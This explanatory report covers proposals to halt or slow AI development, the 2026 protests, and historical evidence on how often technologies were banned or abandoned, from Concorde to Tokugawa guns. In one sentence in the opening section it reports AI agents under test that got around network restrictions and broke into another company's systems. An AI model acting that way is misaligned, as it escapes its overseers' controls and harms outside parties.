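# Halting AI: the historical record, public opinion and the options short of a stop

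## What would it mean to stop AI?

Proposals to stop artificial intelligence (AI) range from permanently ending its development to delaying the training of the largest systems by a few months. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy urged the world to give up some lines of research, including some in robotics, before they produced machines that nobody could control. Stopping AI became a public controversy in March 2023, when Elon Musk and others signed an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. By late 2026 protesters were marching for a pause or a ban, and the heads of leading AI companies had said that development should slow down. Even so, many people who discuss the future of AI treat a stop as impossible and discuss other measures instead.

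The dispute is mostly about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the commentator Alberto judged that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominated the frontier in September 2026. Google DeepMind and Musk's xAI compete with them, and Chinese developers are further back. Some people want the work stopped because they expect it to end in human extinction. Others point to July 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI got around network restrictions and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Marchers also talk about the loss of jobs, farmland and water, and about the concentration of wealth. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) reported a different worry from Joe Benton, who had recently left Anthropic's safety team. He said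 safety researchers feel that their companies are "trapped in a race to build superintelligence", and that anyone who stops will make room for someone less careful.

### Seven terms

Much of the disagreement about stopping AI comes from people using one word for several proposals. The table defines each term as the rest of this report uses it.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | An end to the development of a technology, or of one kind of it, with no planned restart | A carmaker closes its diesel-engine programme for good |
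| Pause (or moratorium) | A stop for a fixed time, or until someone meets a stated condition | A town issues no building permits until it has checked its water supply |
| Slowdown | Continued development at a deliberately lower pace | A software firm moves from monthly to yearly releases so that it can test more |
| Category ban | A prohibition on one kind of system while the rest of the technology goes on | A country forbids leaded petrol and goes on selling unleaded |
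| Restraint | A decision not to develop or use a technology that someone had reason to want | A school can afford face-recognition cameras, and its head wants them, but the governors refuse |
| Abandonment | Giving up a technology already built or under development, for whatever reason | A firm drops a half-finished app when the money runs out |
| Non-adoption | Failure of an available technology to come into wide use | A kitchen gadget sits in the shops for years and hardly anyone buys it |

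Halt, pause, slowdown and category ban are things that a government or a company could do about AI. Restraint, abandonment and non-adoption describe how earlier technologies came to be absent. These are easy to confuse in hindsight, since an unbuilt machine looks the same whatever the reason. Matthijs Maas, who treats restraint as an indefinite decision to hold back, warns in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that when a state turns down a promising weapon because of its risk or cost, later observers tend to assume the weapon would never have worked. Observers can also mistake a lack of money for restraint, but a project that failed for that reason is little evidence of whether anyone can refuse a technology that they want and can afford.

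Category bans and conditional pauses can also amount to halts. A category ban settles how much of a technology to stop but not for how long, so a ban on one kind of AI with no end date is also a halt of that kind. A pause with a condition becomes a halt if nobody can ever meet the condition. Besides the six-month pause, the signatories of the 2023 letter wanted powerful systems developed only once people were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. The magazine Reason (2023) objected that this amounts to asking for nearly perfect foresight, which people do not have. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the AI researcher Grace (2022) accepts that holding back some systems until there is strong confidence in their safety might mean never building them, if they turn out to be inherently unsafe.

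### What people mean by "stop AI"

The non-violent civil resistance group Stop AI wants governments to permanently ban smarter-than-human AI, which it calls artificial general intelligence (AGI). This category ban has no end date, so it would be a halt of one kind of AI. A marcher in Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*, a report on a November 2026 demonstration, used AGI to mean AI at roughly human level. Two people who both want AGI banned may therefore have different systems in mind. The marcher asked for an immediate pause in training the largest systems until people can do it safely.

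A protest in San Francisco the same month mixed several meanings of stopping AI. The organisers called their movement Stop The AI Race, which suggests a halt, but the crowd of about 150 outside OpenAI's headquarters shouted for the brakes and a slower pace. According to enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»*, the protesters demanded a treaty in which the United States and China would ban one category of AI, superintelligence, defined here as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities.

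At a march in London on 5 December, signs read "Stop AI before it stops us" and "It's not too late to regulate". The marchers demanded tighter regulation and a pause in the expansion of data centres, according to ETV Bharat's *'One Of The Most Pressing Issues:' Protesters March Against AI In London* (2026). Neither measure would end AI development. The word "stop" is used just as loosely in print. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* calls for a stop to the development of AI models until there has been "a proper discussion on AI safety". That would be a pause, and the condition is too vague for anyone to say when it would end.

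Some writers are more specific. The essay Keep the Future Human proposes prohibiting uncontrollable AGI and superintelligence while continuing to build many other forms of AI as tools. This is the clearest example of a category ban. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, comes closest to proposing a halt. He wrote "We need to shut it all down" about a week after the letter appeared, because he thought its six-month pause was insufficient.

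The slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 is at the other end of the range. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Under his proposal, companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Musk agreed with him the same day. "Slowing down" is also imprecise. Grace includes three things in it: slower progress in general, a shift of effort from riskier work to other work, and a stop to whole categories of work until there is good reason to think them safe. The last would count here as a pause, and perhaps as a halt.

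### The argument for setting a stop aside

People who dismiss a stop seldom write out all their reasons in one place. Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. Societies rarely halt an invention.
2. The public does not want AI halted; it wants AI guided.
3. Governments would not agree to a halt.
4. So the choice lies among other options, such as regulation, safety research or a managed pace.

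The three premises correspond to three ways a halt might happen. Inventors and investors might drop the technology, voters might demand a halt, or states might impose one. If none of these can happen, there is little point in arguing over whether a halt would be good.

The first premise is an inference from history, so its strength depends on the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely an outcome is. Weapons, medicines and consumer goods may well lead to different estimates. The premise often rests on a stronger belief that technology follows a fixed path whatever anyone decides. Grace found this attitude common in 2022 even among people who feared that AI would kill everyone. They would spend years trying to make a superhuman machine safe, but thought it absurd to try to persuade people not to build one.

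The second premise is about opinion, which polls can test if they ask about a halt rather than about AI in general. The older form of the premise was about persuasion. One objection Grace lists having heard is that it is practically impossible to convince AI professors of the danger, let alone any real fraction of humanity.

The third premise usually rests on rivalry between states. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the idea of stopping, or even substantially slowing, the technology "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost follows from having enough data and computing power. If one company held back, others would get there nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian states would carry on. He saw no way to enforce an agreement on those states. He thought a slight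 moderation was possible, by denying them advanced chips for a few years and using the lead to build more carefully. The first official reactions to his September plan fit the premise. According to Alberto, President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook".

Some of the protesters accept the same reasoning about rivals but draw the opposite conclusion. One of them said in San Francisco that OpenAI would take the lead if only Anthropic slowed down, and China would if only the United States did, so only a treaty would help. Both sides agree that a company or country acting alone would achieve little, but they disagree about whether an agreement is possible.

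The numbered argument is about whether a halt is feasible, which is a separate question from whether it is desirable, though people often argue the two together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) describes stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes that it can be safe. The second and third bear only on desirability, and he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was out of reach. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares dispute the point about benefits in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They reply that nobody can enjoy the benefits of a superintelligence that has killed everyone, and that in their experience people who say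 humanity cannot stop have not grasped the size of the threat.

Each premise may hold for a permanent halt and fail for a smaller measure. A historical record with few permanent endings could still contain many pauses. Someone who would hate to lose the AI tools they use at work might still welcome a ban on superintelligence. Governments are perhaps the hardest case, because even a narrow ban needs verification, a way for each party to check that the others are complying. But two states that would never give up a whole industry might still agree to ban one product they both fear. Conversely, evidence that societies often pause a technology does not show that they could end one.

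People also disagree about how much a measure short of a full stop would help. Yudkowsky objected that the pause would not be enough. In 2023 Amodei thought a pause made little sense because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had then. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Grace suspects that people often dismiss a delay because they mistakenly treat a temporary one as no delay at all.

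### Joy's case for relinquishment

An early statement of the opposite view came from Joy (2000), a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. His essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in the magazine *Wired* in April 2000, focused on the dangers of genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building machines at the scale of molecules) and robotics. He expected computers powerful enough for intelligent robots by about 2030. He thought these fields differed from nuclear weapons because their products could copy themselves, and because a small group would need only knowledge to misuse them, with no rare materials or large plants. Companies were also developing them for profit, whereas governments had developed the bomb.

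Joy argued for what he called relinquishment, which meant holding back the most dangerous technologies by not pursuing some kinds of knowledge. He reached this conclusion by ruling out two alternatives. Humanity might escape into space, but most people would stay behind, and the danger might follow those who left. It might also build shields, such as the artificial immune system that the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed against runaway nanomachines. Joy answered that such a shield could itself attack the living world, and that defences of this kind would come too late or be as dangerous as the things they guarded against.

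Joy cited the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons as evidence against the claim that nobody gives up a powerful technology. He thought the country had acted out of self-interest. The weapons would take enormous effort to create but could then be copied easily, so a country that invented them would be arming its enemies. He admitted that the newer technologies would be harder to control. He reasoned that verification gets harder the more a forbidden activity resembles a permitted one, and that commercial research in these fields looks much the same whether or not its purpose is harmless. Inspectors would need access to companies' secrets and computer networks as well as their buildings, on an unprecedented scale, and he expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. He also asked scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues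 who broke it.

He thought time was short. Ideas, unlike uranium, need no mining, and anyone can copy them, so a society that waited for proof of the danger might lose the chance to act.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, replied within months. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that these developments were inevitable and that the right response was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight, going directly from the first premise to the conclusion. Amodei read Joy's essay when it came out and says it affected him deeply, but in a footnote to his January 2026 essay he rejects "broad 'relinquishment' of whole areas of technology". In places, Joy wrote more narrowly of giving up "certain" technologies within the three fields, without specifying which ones.

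## How often has a technology been halted?

Testing the claim that societies rarely halt an invention requires counting cases. The claim already influences policy. At US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, industry witnesses often described the development of AI as unavoidable, according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), and Senator Blumenthal drew on the same belief to argue that attempts to pause it were unfeasible. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher (2025) argues that prominent disputes about AI's future are really about how technology changes over time, though they seem to be about the machines. Kevin Kelly, Matthijs Maas and Katja Grace have each surveyed the historical record and reached conflicting conclusions.

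### Forty bans in a thousand years

In *The Futility of Prohibition* (2006), a post on his website The Technium, the technology writer Kelly described his search for every large-scale prohibition of a technology in the last 1,000 years. He counted only official injunctions against a specific technology by a culture, religious group or nation, leaving out bans by individuals and small localities. He found about 40 cases, or one every 25 years, and concluded that it is very hard to say no to technology. He thought that people adopt new things by default and that few technologies fail to spread for any reason.

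He also concluded that bans do not last. A few held for centuries, but in periods when technology itself took centuries to change. When he plotted the length of each ban against the year it began, the later bans were shorter. He attributes this to products becoming obsolete faster, and to banned technologies thriving in other countries and eventually returning. "Prohibitions are in effect postponements", he wrote, and according to the blog post *Technology is both constructive and destructive* (2011) he repeated the point in his book *What Technology Wants*. He accepts that a delay can be useful, because a better replacement may appear in the meantime. His conclusion is therefore a much stronger argument against a halt than against a pause, which is meant to be temporary.

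The chart has a serious fault, because Kelly plotted only bans that had ended. Suppose that rulers imposed a 10-year ban and a 300-year ban every century. A chart drawn in 2006 would include both bans begun in 1600, which lasted 155 years on average, but only the 10-year ban begun in 1900, since the other would run until 2200. The average would seem to fall from 155 years to 10 although nothing had changed. Statisticians call this problem right-censoring, which occurs when observation stops before some of the cases have finished.

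Yousef, Ye and Cheng (2026) had the same difficulty with patents in *Learning and Predicting Patent Technology Reuse Trajectories from Emergence-Time Signals*. They wanted to follow each new technology for 20 years, but only 34% of those in their data had appeared early enough. They kept the others and checked where the cut-off distorted their results. Kelly could similarly have recorded each ban still in force as having lasted "at least" its length so far. His chart is weak evidence that bans have become shorter, though they may well have.

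The word "postponement" also makes his conclusion hard to test, because a ban that has lapsed counts as a postponement and a ban still in force can be described as one that has not ended yet.

Kelly's rule requires an official injunction, so it excludes many of the ways a technology can stop, such as a company cancelling a project, a funder withdrawing, or scientists treating a line of research as off limits. Counting treaties gives a different total. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, analysed a database of 128 arms control treaties signed between 1817 and 2021, three times Kelly's total in about a fifth of the time.

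But many of those treaties are not bans. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that some arms control agreements only cap the number of weapons or restrict how armies use them. A signature also does not prove that anyone stopped, and Wan and colleagues found that nearly 40% of the treaties had no oversight. Scharre and Lamberth call an agreement successful only if states hold back, and they point out that states occasionally do so by tacit understanding, without a treaty. Like Kelly, they still think arms control is the exception and that states mostly compete in military technology without limits.

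### Technologies that people forget

Maas searched more widely, including delay, restraint and abandonment from any cause, and compiled a preliminary list of about 160 candidate cases. In his Verfassungsblog essay, he sorts some of the delays by apparent cause: inventors overlooked an opportunity, investors wrongly believed that the law forbade a machine, customers preferred something else, officials quarrelled, or earlier investment had drawn money and attention elsewhere. Most of his examples of abandonment are government projects, and many are weapons.

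Maas thinks people underestimate how often technologies have been halted because they remember new weapons and failed treaties better than proposals that nobody built. He adds that his list may be too short, since it contains only cases with public records. There may also be technologies whose absence now seems so natural that nobody suspects they were ever a real option.

The argument is plausible, but it provides no estimate of the error's size. People also forget ideas that were never any good, so even if historians recovered every forgotten project, they would still not know how many of the missing technologies someone had wanted and refused.

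Maas says that many cases on his list need much more analysis, and he calls his scores for the strength of restraint subjective. He chose cases that looked like delay or restraint, so the list cannot show how often comparable technologies went ahead. Even well-known cases are uncertain. Maas says Japan's ban on firearms lasted 250 years, while Kelly says it lasted one century.

It is even harder to establish why a technology was halted. Maas finds that concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure was the real reason in only a few cases. In others, the people in charge thought the technology too expensive or unworkable, or they lost a political fight. The surviving records can also mislead. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) reports that ethical concerns contributed in 81 of the 91 abandoned systems it examined from a public database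 of AI incidents and controversies. Chappidi and Singh also surveyed practitioners about projects they had worked on, which yielded 12 abandoned systems and five that respondents thought their organisations should have abandoned. Ethical concerns appeared in only three of these 17 cases, compared with 14 for technical problems and nine for lack of resources.

The survey is small, and the two sources cover different kinds of project. The database mostly records systems that reached the public and caused a scandal, while many of the practitioners' projects ended before release. Even so, a historian who had only the public record would conclude that ethical concerns usually stop AI projects, and would probably be wrong. People could make the same mistake about older technologies they remember for the controversy around them.

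### Restraint as an ordinary event

Grace makes the most sweeping claim of the three. She rejects the idea that technology follows a fixed path, writing that the world "barely pursues any technologies". Part of her argument is that people don't build useless machines. Nobody builds a machine to spread caviar on roads, for example, and nobody needs a treaty to prevent it. Grace thinks some kinds of AI may be similar. If a system would probably destroy its makers along with everyone else, it is worth less to them than the caviar machine, and they have no economic incentive to build it, though they might still do so by mistake.

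The rest of her argument concerns technologies that do have value. She lists about ten areas, among them nuclear energy, some medical research and human genetic modification, where she guesses that worries about safety or ethics have greatly slowed progress or uptake. She also thinks small obstacles can cause long delays even when nobody is trying to slow anything down. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. She infers that economic forces are weaker than people think, and that people make real choices about technology.

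Her list is a set of guesses, as she says herself, and most of the items are slowdowns or local bans, not halts.

AI Impacts, the research group that published her essay, has tried to compile such a list more rigorously. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone might have expected to gain a lot from a technology but did not pursue it because it would have harmed others. This rule is stricter than Maas's, since it requires both a temptation and a particular motive. However, the researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching related writing, which favours cases already famous as examples of restraint. By October 2023 they had investigated three: geoengineering, nuclear power and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists 11 more that might fit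 the rule, all marked as not yet investigated.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that, in the three cases it investigated, society gave up benefits worth hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars. But a company can be tempted only by the share it could keep, which might have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. The group calls this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation.

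### How the denominator decides the answer

Kelly thinks people reject very few technologies, and Grace thinks they pursue very few. Both can be right, because Kelly means technologies that someone has introduced, most of which spread, while Grace means every machine that people could build, most of which remain unbuilt.

Kelly's figure of 40 bans in 1,000 years is a rate per year, so it doesn't measure how likely any one technology is to be banned. That likelihood is the number of bans divided by the number of technologies that could have attracted one. If nations had found 100 inventions alarming enough to consider banning, 40 bans would be 40%. Yousef and colleagues count a technology as new when a US patent first combines two classification codes, and they study 201,710 such technologies from about two decades. Forty bans among those would be 0.02%. Their total is a poor denominator for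 this purpose because they kept only combinations that later patents reused at least 20 times, so a technology that its inventors gave up early would not be in the data.

Nuclear weapons show the same effect with real cases, as the success rate of restraint depends heavily on which states or programmes one counts. Maas counts 31 to 38 weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and says they abandoned most of them. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 states that at least explored the idea of a programme, 17 that launched one and ten that acquired weapons they could deliver. Van der Meer (2023), in *Not That Bad*, notes that nine of the world's more than 190 states now have nuclear weapons, and that South Africa destroyed its arsenal.

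| What one counts | Total | Outcome | Share without the weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states | More than 190 | Nine have nuclear weapons | About 95% |
| States that explored a programme | 31 | Ten acquired weapons | 68% |
| States that launched a programme | 17 | Ten acquired weapons | 41% |
| States that acquired weapons | 10 | One gave them up | 10% |
| Nuclear weapons as a technology | 1 | They still exist | 0% |

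Every row is accurate, but each measures something different. Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, writes that far more nations have legally forsworn nuclear weapons than have not, but that comparison covers all states, most of which never explored a programme. The 68% is better evidence that governments can turn back after showing an interest, though some of them had only considered the idea. States that launched a programme were more likely than not to get the bomb.

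The categories are also open to dispute. Jo and Gartzke's codebook for their data on nuclear programmes records Australia and Egypt as never having had one, because Australia's work is treated as part of a British project and Egypt failed to obtain the large reactors it needed. Another researcher could reasonably count Egypt as a state that tried and gave up. The number of launched programmes also varies, since one published summary of the paper by Bleek gives 16 instead of 17.

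Which row matters for AI depends on the danger being considered. The states that explored or launched a programme are the relevant cases for judging whether a particular government could be persuaded to hold back. But if a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, all builders would have to stop, and the last row is the relevant one. AI Impacts makes a similar point about its own cases, noting that two nuclear power plants are about twice as risky as one, but one powerful AI system might endanger the whole world.

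### Were they just bad technologies?

Critics of these lists reply that many of the cases were poor technologies. Maas suggests that early electric cars lost out partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring, but weak batteries seem a simpler explanation. A technology that disappeared because it worked badly is a weak precedent for AI, which already earns its makers a lot of money. Scharre and Lamberth give the critics some support, observing that most successful weapons bans cover weapons that are not particularly effective. They consider military value the most important influence on whether states want a ban, but they think it is an oversimplification to say that states cannot ban any weapon with military value.

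We can't always tell whether a technology failed because it was poor or because people held it back. Engineers improve a technology by building it, so opposition can keep it expensive or unreliable, and those flaws then look like the reason it failed. AI Impacts thinks this happened with nuclear power after about 1970, when regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants and the industry learned more slowly how to build them cheaply. Better batteries might likewise have come sooner if more people had bought electric cars.

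The critics want to exclude worthless technologies from the reference class because AI is valuable. Grace uses her caviar machine to suggest that some future AI may be worthless too. A historical count can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what such a system would do. Her comparison also helps her case only if the people building the system believe it would be disastrous, and she accepts that they may not.

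### What a fair count would need

A fair count would start with a list of technologies chosen without regard to what became of them, and old forecasts are one possible source. Van der Meer reports that forecasters in the early decades of the Cold War expected 20 to 25 states to have nuclear weapons within a few decades, and named Sweden, West Germany and Japan among the likely ones. Comparing those names with the nine states that have the weapons avoids much of the problem of memory, since the forecasters wrote the list before anyone knew the result. But forecasts have their own bias, because many forecasters failed to distinguish states that could build the bomb from states that wanted it.

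For each technology, researchers would need evidence that a particular company or government wanted it, could afford it and expected to keep enough of the benefit. To establish motives, they would need internal records as well as public statements. They would have to decide before starting whether to count technologies, countries or projects, and keep to that choice. They would also have to record a ten-year delay, a ban in one country and a worldwide end to a technology separately, and include bans still in force. None of the lists by Kelly, Maas, Grace or AI Impacts meets all these conditions.

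Some of this can be done on a smaller scale. *The Law of Stop* (2026) counts how many harmful incidents involving AI systems ended with someone stopping the system. In about 80% of them nobody did, and resolving the disputed cases the other way would raise that to about 86%. Companies, agencies or courts made most of the 241 stops. Readers can see the denominator and how much the result depends on judgement. But the study counts stops of individual systems, and withdrawing one chatbot does not prevent anyone from building another.

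## Which technologies were dropped, and which bans lapsed?

The novelist Ewan Morrison (2025) argues that societies have often abandoned technologies they had already developed, citing London's electric taxi and Concorde, the supersonic airliner. Maas adds nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet computer network, and passenger airships would fit on either list. All five disappeared or never came into use, but mostly because of cost, breakdowns or a better rival.

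| Technology | When it ended | Who ended it | Main reason given | Has it come back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London's electric cabs | 1899 | The company that ran them | They lost money | Yes, as a different machine, from about 2018 |
| Passenger airships | 1930 (Britain), 1937–40 (Germany) | Governments | Fatal crashes, no safe lifting gas | Only for sightseeing |
| US nuclear-powered aircraft | 1961 | President Kennedy | No useful aircraft in prospect | Not with a crew |
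| Supersonic airliners | 1971 (US project), 2003 (Concorde) | Congress; British Airways and Air France | Noise and cost; falling demand | Not in passenger service |
| OGAS, a Soviet computer network | 1970 | The Politburo | Cost, and ministries' objections | No, though other networks arrived |

### Electric cabs and airships

Walter Bersey's first dozen or so electric cabs appeared in London on 19 August 1897. Workers at the city's only charging station used hydraulic lifts to change a cab's batteries in two or three minutes, according to Hurley, in *The Surprisingly Old Story Of London’s First Ever Electric Taxi*. But after six months the cabs had become noisy, and their vibration was damaging the glass plates in the batteries. Each cab weighed about two tonnes and wore out its tyres quickly, and horse-drawn cabs were often faster. The company lost £6,200 in its first year, as The Engineer's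 *August 1897* records. The Science Museum's catalogue entry *Bersey electric cab* attributes the closure in August 1899 to breakdowns and the high cost of batteries and tyres.

The firm abandoned its cabs after London had failed to adopt them. Nobody had banned them, and Parliament had just relaxed the old rule that a person must walk in front of every motor vehicle. Grace's Guide's *London Electrical Cab Co* gives 71 cabs in operation in December 1898, in a city with more than 10,000 licensed hansom cabs.

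Historians disagree about how much the technology was to blame. Kirsch and Mom (2002), in *Visions of Transportation*, studied the Electric Vehicle Company, a larger American venture that ran from 1897 to 1912. Earlier historians had mostly treated it as a firm that bet on inferior technology. Kirsch and Mom argue that its business model also failed, because it wanted to sell rides from a central fleet and people came to prefer owning a car. They still count batteries as a problem. For a similar company in Paris, they judge that doubling the energy a battery held would not have been enough, because the main problem was how fast batteries wore out. Electric trucks suited urban delivery, and many fleets used them into the 1920s.

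Nobody decided to pause the use of electric cabs in London or set a condition for their return, though Morrison describes their long absence as a pause of 122 years. They returned with a push from a regulator. Since 2018 Transport for London has required every newly licensed taxi to be able to run without exhaust emissions (TfL, *More than half of London’s black taxis are zero emission capable*). By May 2026, 9,505 of the city's 13,676 taxis met that standard, according to TaxiPoint's *Is there light at the end of the tunnel?* (2026). The most common model has a petrol engine to extend its range, so most of these cabs are still not fully electric.

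Britain gave up passenger airships after the R101 crashed in France on its first overseas voyage in October 1930, killing 48 people. Germany's *Hindenburg* carried passengers across the Atlantic in 1936, then caught fire while landing in New Jersey on 6 May 1937, killing 36 people. The Zeppelin company hoped to continue with helium, which does not burn, but the United States produced nearly all the world's supply and in 1938 refused to sell any to Nazi Germany for fear of military use. Hermann Göring, who ran German aviation, had the last two large airships broken up for their metal in 1940.

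The United States stopped Germany's passenger airships by refusing to sell it helium. The refusal probably affected when airship travel ended more than whether it ended. Pan American's flying boats began carrying passengers across the Atlantic in 1939, in about half the *Hindenburg*'s time. Small Zeppelins have taken sightseers over southern Germany since 2001, but no airline has revived long-distance airship service.

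### Nuclear aircraft and the Soviet network

Governments paid for the next two technologies, so a political decision was enough to end them. From 1946 to 1961, the US Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission spent about $1 billion trying to develop a nuclear-powered bomber that could stay in the air for days. GAO's audit, *Review of Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* (1963), found that the programme was still at the research stage when it ended. Nobody had built a prototype or flown an aeroplane on nuclear power, and the programme's aims had changed often.

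President Kennedy cancelled the nuclear aircraft programme on 28 March 1961 in a message to Congress about the defence budget. Time's *Grounded by the Budget* reported that he called a militarily useful aircraft "still very remote" and said even a first experimental flight would cost at least another billion dollars. General Electric, which had been developing an engine, disputed this. Its review concluded that the programme ended mainly because the military had no specific need for a slow aircraft that could stay up for a long time. Maas attributes the end of nuclear aircraft to worries about risk as well as cost. A crash that scattered a reactor would have been dangerous, but neither Kennedy's stated reason nor General Electric's depends on that, and if either is right, the United States gave up very little by cancelling the programme.

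No crewed aircraft has flown on nuclear power since. An uncrewed one doesn't need heavy shielding, and in October 2025 Russia announced that a nuclear-powered cruise missile, the Burevestnik, had flown about 14,000 kilometres. The United States had dropped a similar missile in the 1960s. Nuclear-powered flight was revived for a different use after it had seemed unworkable.

OGAS is harder to classify. The mathematician Viktor Glushkov proposed it in 1962 as a network to join computers in factories, regional centres and Moscow, so that planners could manage the Soviet economy with up-to-date figures. Maas says only, in his Verfassungsblog essay, that a Soviet committee "pulled the plug". The media historian Benjamin Peters gives a fuller account in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016). The Politburo, the country's top decision-making body, considered the plan in October 1970, and the finance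 minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed it. The leaders approved a reduced programme of computer centres without the national network to connect them. Peters mostly blames ministries and officials who were protecting their own budgets and influence.

OGAS fits the definition of restraint better than the electric cabs do, because Glushkov badly wanted the network and it might have been valuable. But the people who stopped it were not worried that it would harm anyone outside the bureaucracy. The case is evidence that officials can block a promising technology when it threatens their position. Computer networks spread anyway, and Soviet programmers connected to the internet in 1990.

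### Supersonic flight over the United States

Supersonic airliners were both dropped for cost and restricted by law, and the two are hard to separate. Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in 1962, and the next year Kennedy committed the United States to a bigger, faster rival. An aircraft flying faster than sound trails a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a boom all along its route. *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?*, in Popular Science, describes how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, tested public tolerance in 1964 by exposing Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for six months. The share of residents who said they could live with the booms fell from 91% to 73%, and the FAA pointed to the 73% as good news. The share who were more than a little annoyed rose from 37% to 56%.

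William Shurcliff, a Harvard-trained physicist, founded a league against the sonic boom in 1967 and argued that people would never get used to the noise. He wanted to end the whole American supersonic airliner project, and the league had about 230 members within three months. Environmental groups joined the campaign, atmospheric scientists warned that the exhaust might damage the ozone layer, and economists doubted that the aircraft would ever pay for itself. Congress stopped the funding in 1971, partly to protect the public from harm and partly to avoid spending more on a project that might lose money. The vote alone can't show which reason was decisive.

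The ban came two years later, and since 1973 civil aircraft have needed special permission to exceed the speed of sound over the United States. The FAA reviewed its reasoning in *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). Its objection was to sonic booms, but researchers could not say what level of boom was acceptable, and nobody could monitor or control booms well enough to enforce a limit, so the agency restricted speed instead. It also said that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground. The ban therefore resembled a pause with an unwritten technical condition for lifting it, although it had no end date.

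Concorde entered service in January 1976 and flew mostly over oceans. A 1978 rule also barred flights to or from US airports from creating sonic booms outside the country that reached US shores. British Airways and Air France, the only airlines to operate Concorde, retired it in 2003, three years after a fatal crash near Paris, citing low demand and rising maintenance costs. Morrison counts it among his halted technologies, but it flew for 27 years and the airlines stopped flying it for commercial reasons. The American ban helped make it unprofitable by closing overland routes, so Concorde's commercial record is limited evidence of whether supersonic travel could succeed.

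The rule changed little for decades. The FAA proposed takeoff and landing noise limits for new supersonic aircraft in 1990 but withdrew them in 1994, saying that it needed more research. Congress told the agency in 2018 to take the lead on supersonic standards, and in 2021 the FAA made it easier to apply for permission to run test flights. In June 2025, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban. His deadline was 3 December 2025, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), but the FAA did not sign a proposal until 30 June 2026.

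The proposal would replace the speed limit with a limit on the boom, which could raise pressure on the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Popular Science's figure for Concorde works out at about 2 pounds, or 18 times as much. Pilots could meet the limit with a technique called Mach cutoff, which involves flying at a speed and altitude where, in the right weather, the atmosphere bends the shock wave back up before it reaches the ground. The company Boom Supersonic demonstrated this in February 2025, and NASA had measured the effect in earlier research. An aircraft as loud as Concorde would still have to slow down over land.

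The ban remained in force after the proposal was signed. The FAA also has to set noise standards for takeoff and landing, and it aims to finish both sets of rules by mid-2027, according to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026). The agency does not expect any manufacturer to apply for approval of an airliner based on the first rule alone. In March 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would require the agency to allow flights whose booms do not reach the ground. The bill was still pending in the Senate in July, according to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026). Popular Science objects that nobody has yet tested how communities respond to the new aircraft, and that the old economic and environmental problems remain.

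### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

The Tokugawa shoguns, Japan's military rulers from 1603 to 1868, never abolished guns, although Kelly describes a ban lasting a century and Maas one lasting 250 years. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) made famous the story that Japan had mastered an advanced weapon and gone back to the sword. Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them by the thousand. The shoguns later took control of the main gunsmiths and required licences. In the late 1680s they ordered a national inspection of guns in villages and confiscated many of them.

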